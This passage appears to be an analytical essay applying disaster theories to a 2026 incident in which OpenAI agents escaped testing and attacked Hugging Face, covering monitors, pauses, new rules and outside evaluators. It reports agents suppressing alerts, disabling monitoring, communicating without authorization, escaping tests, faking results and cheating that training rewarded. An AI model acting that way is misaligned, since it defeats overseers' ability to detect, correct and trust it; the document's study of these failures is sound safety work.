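Monitoring may have the same weakness. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company reported in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Monitoring that an agent can disable depends on the agent's good behavior.

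All this supports the prediction, but only qualitatively, because nobody has published the separate error rates needed to calculate how much more often the safeguards failed together than they would have by chance. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion, since it calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" in its technical report.

### Test results that got worse

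Dekker's theory led to the prediction that evaluations would narrow while models kept passing them, but models have not kept passing them. Anthropic reports that its models now show enough knowledge of biology to get through most of the tests it can run quickly. Because these tests measure dangerous capabilities, doing well on them is a bad result, and the company says it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It also said in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

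At least one developer has also delayed a release, though not necessarily because of test results. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was delaying its upcoming Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices. OpenAI cited Astra's capabilities and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. The worse results and this delay together make up most of what was supposed to refute the prediction, although they came at different companies.

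Dekker's supporters can still point out that testing isn't keeping up. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biology, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. It would have been better to predict that the tests would stop giving clear answers. Unlike the Air Force's inspectors, who were wrongly confident before 2007, Anthropic says openly that it is unsure.

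### Two pauses and many new rules

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned run on hold. On September 20, another model in training got limited internet access. The Chinese site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

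Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic separately delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said this decision was unrelated to any safety incident, so the delay can't count as learning from one.

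Rules multiplied at OpenAI, as predicted:

- Monitors must now read the reasoning of the more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation.
- Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- Every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification.
- A central system called Control Room can stop a model within 35 seconds.

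The last of these has a sensible design. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks the models until someone repairs it, so safety doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it is a goal and not yet the company's practice.

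The September incident was in effect an unplanned test of the new arrangements. By OpenAI's account, its monitor caught the problem and the company halted the work, whereas in the summer nearly two months had passed between the first observation and the shutdown. That is a clear improvement, but it is only one incident, and the company is reporting on its own performance.

False alarms could weaken the new rules. Anthropic found three escapes in about 141,000 runs. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of such escapes and wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000. In a million runs, it would catch nearly all of the roughly 21 escapes and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of its alerts would be real. People who find nothing in 49 of every 50 alerts will come to expect false alarms. OpenAI sends round-the-clock pages only for the most severe alerts, which should help.

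Nobody outside the company has checked whether staff write the safety justifications with care or copy them from the last task. The prediction about compliance for show can't be tested until somebody publishes figures such as how many justifications reviewers reject, or runs real surprise tests.

### What people inside OpenAI knew

The Hugging Face attack fits Turner's account of disasters unusually well. One team saw the unauthorized communication in late May, and responders saw it again on June 27. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the compromised service on July 5 did not know about the communication or its significance. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume.

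OpenAI also found a sign that nobody had looked for earlier when it reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model. Complex cheating had become more common as the run went on, and the training had rewarded some of it.

Only part of this is incubation in Turner's sense. On June 27, the on-call staff had traced the activity to its source and decided that the evaluation could continue. That looks more like an ordinary misjudgment than missing information.

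Nobody independent has confirmed who knew what, and a company facing lawsuits would rather say that its leaders didn't know than that they took a chance. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the escape only from Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its report that its own alert on July 19 revealed the escape. OpenAI's version is more believable because it is more detailed and the report also includes the damaging dates in May and June.

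Testimony from employees adds less than one might expect. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on keeping AI systems under control, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had become a lower priority than products. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed that year, has said he wrote an internal memo in 2023 calling the company's security badly inadequate, but his concern was that foreign spies would steal its secrets.

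These statements show that some insiders were worried. None describes agents getting out of a test, so by the strict standard they aren't warnings of this event. People who leave in protest are also unrepresentative, since colleagues who thought the company was careful enough had little reason to write about it. The support for this prediction comes from the dated observations in OpenAI's report.

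### Learning or the start of a cycle?

After 2008 the Air Force's tougher rules improved its handling of weapons, but they also helped push missile crews into hiding their mistakes. A few months of improvement at OpenAI could therefore mean either that the company is learning or that it is starting the same cycle.

OpenAI has at least begun better than the Air Force did. The Air Force first spoke of an isolated incident and kept its investigation secret. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", published an account that embarrassed the company, let outsiders read the agents' records, and twice stopped valuable work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that some details are still missing, such as the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

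The industry's record on reporting is worse. Developers have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI promised in September to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain."

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from several major developers faked results, escaped from tests or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California says that OpenAI alone has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Judging by these two counts, outsiders seem to know of only some of the cases, though the counts probably use different definitions.

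Competition is the most obvious threat to what OpenAI has learned. The company says that its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Much the same difficulty led Anthropic to give up its pledge. According to InfoCom, OpenAI now proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The proposal is reasonable, though a company that has just paused also gains from rules that bind its rivals. Researchers also told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security won't by itself prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

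Outside evaluators may be the best protection against a repeat of the Air Force's cycle. On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a six-person Apollo team will spend four months at the company.

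Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of this promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Apollo may publish its conclusions even if they are unfavorable and may say where OpenAI's redactions limit them, whereas the Air Force could overrule its outside inspectors.

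However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This restriction could matter a great deal for finding hidden shortcuts, because at Minot the inspection reports showed nothing wrong, and investigators learned what crews really did by talking to them.
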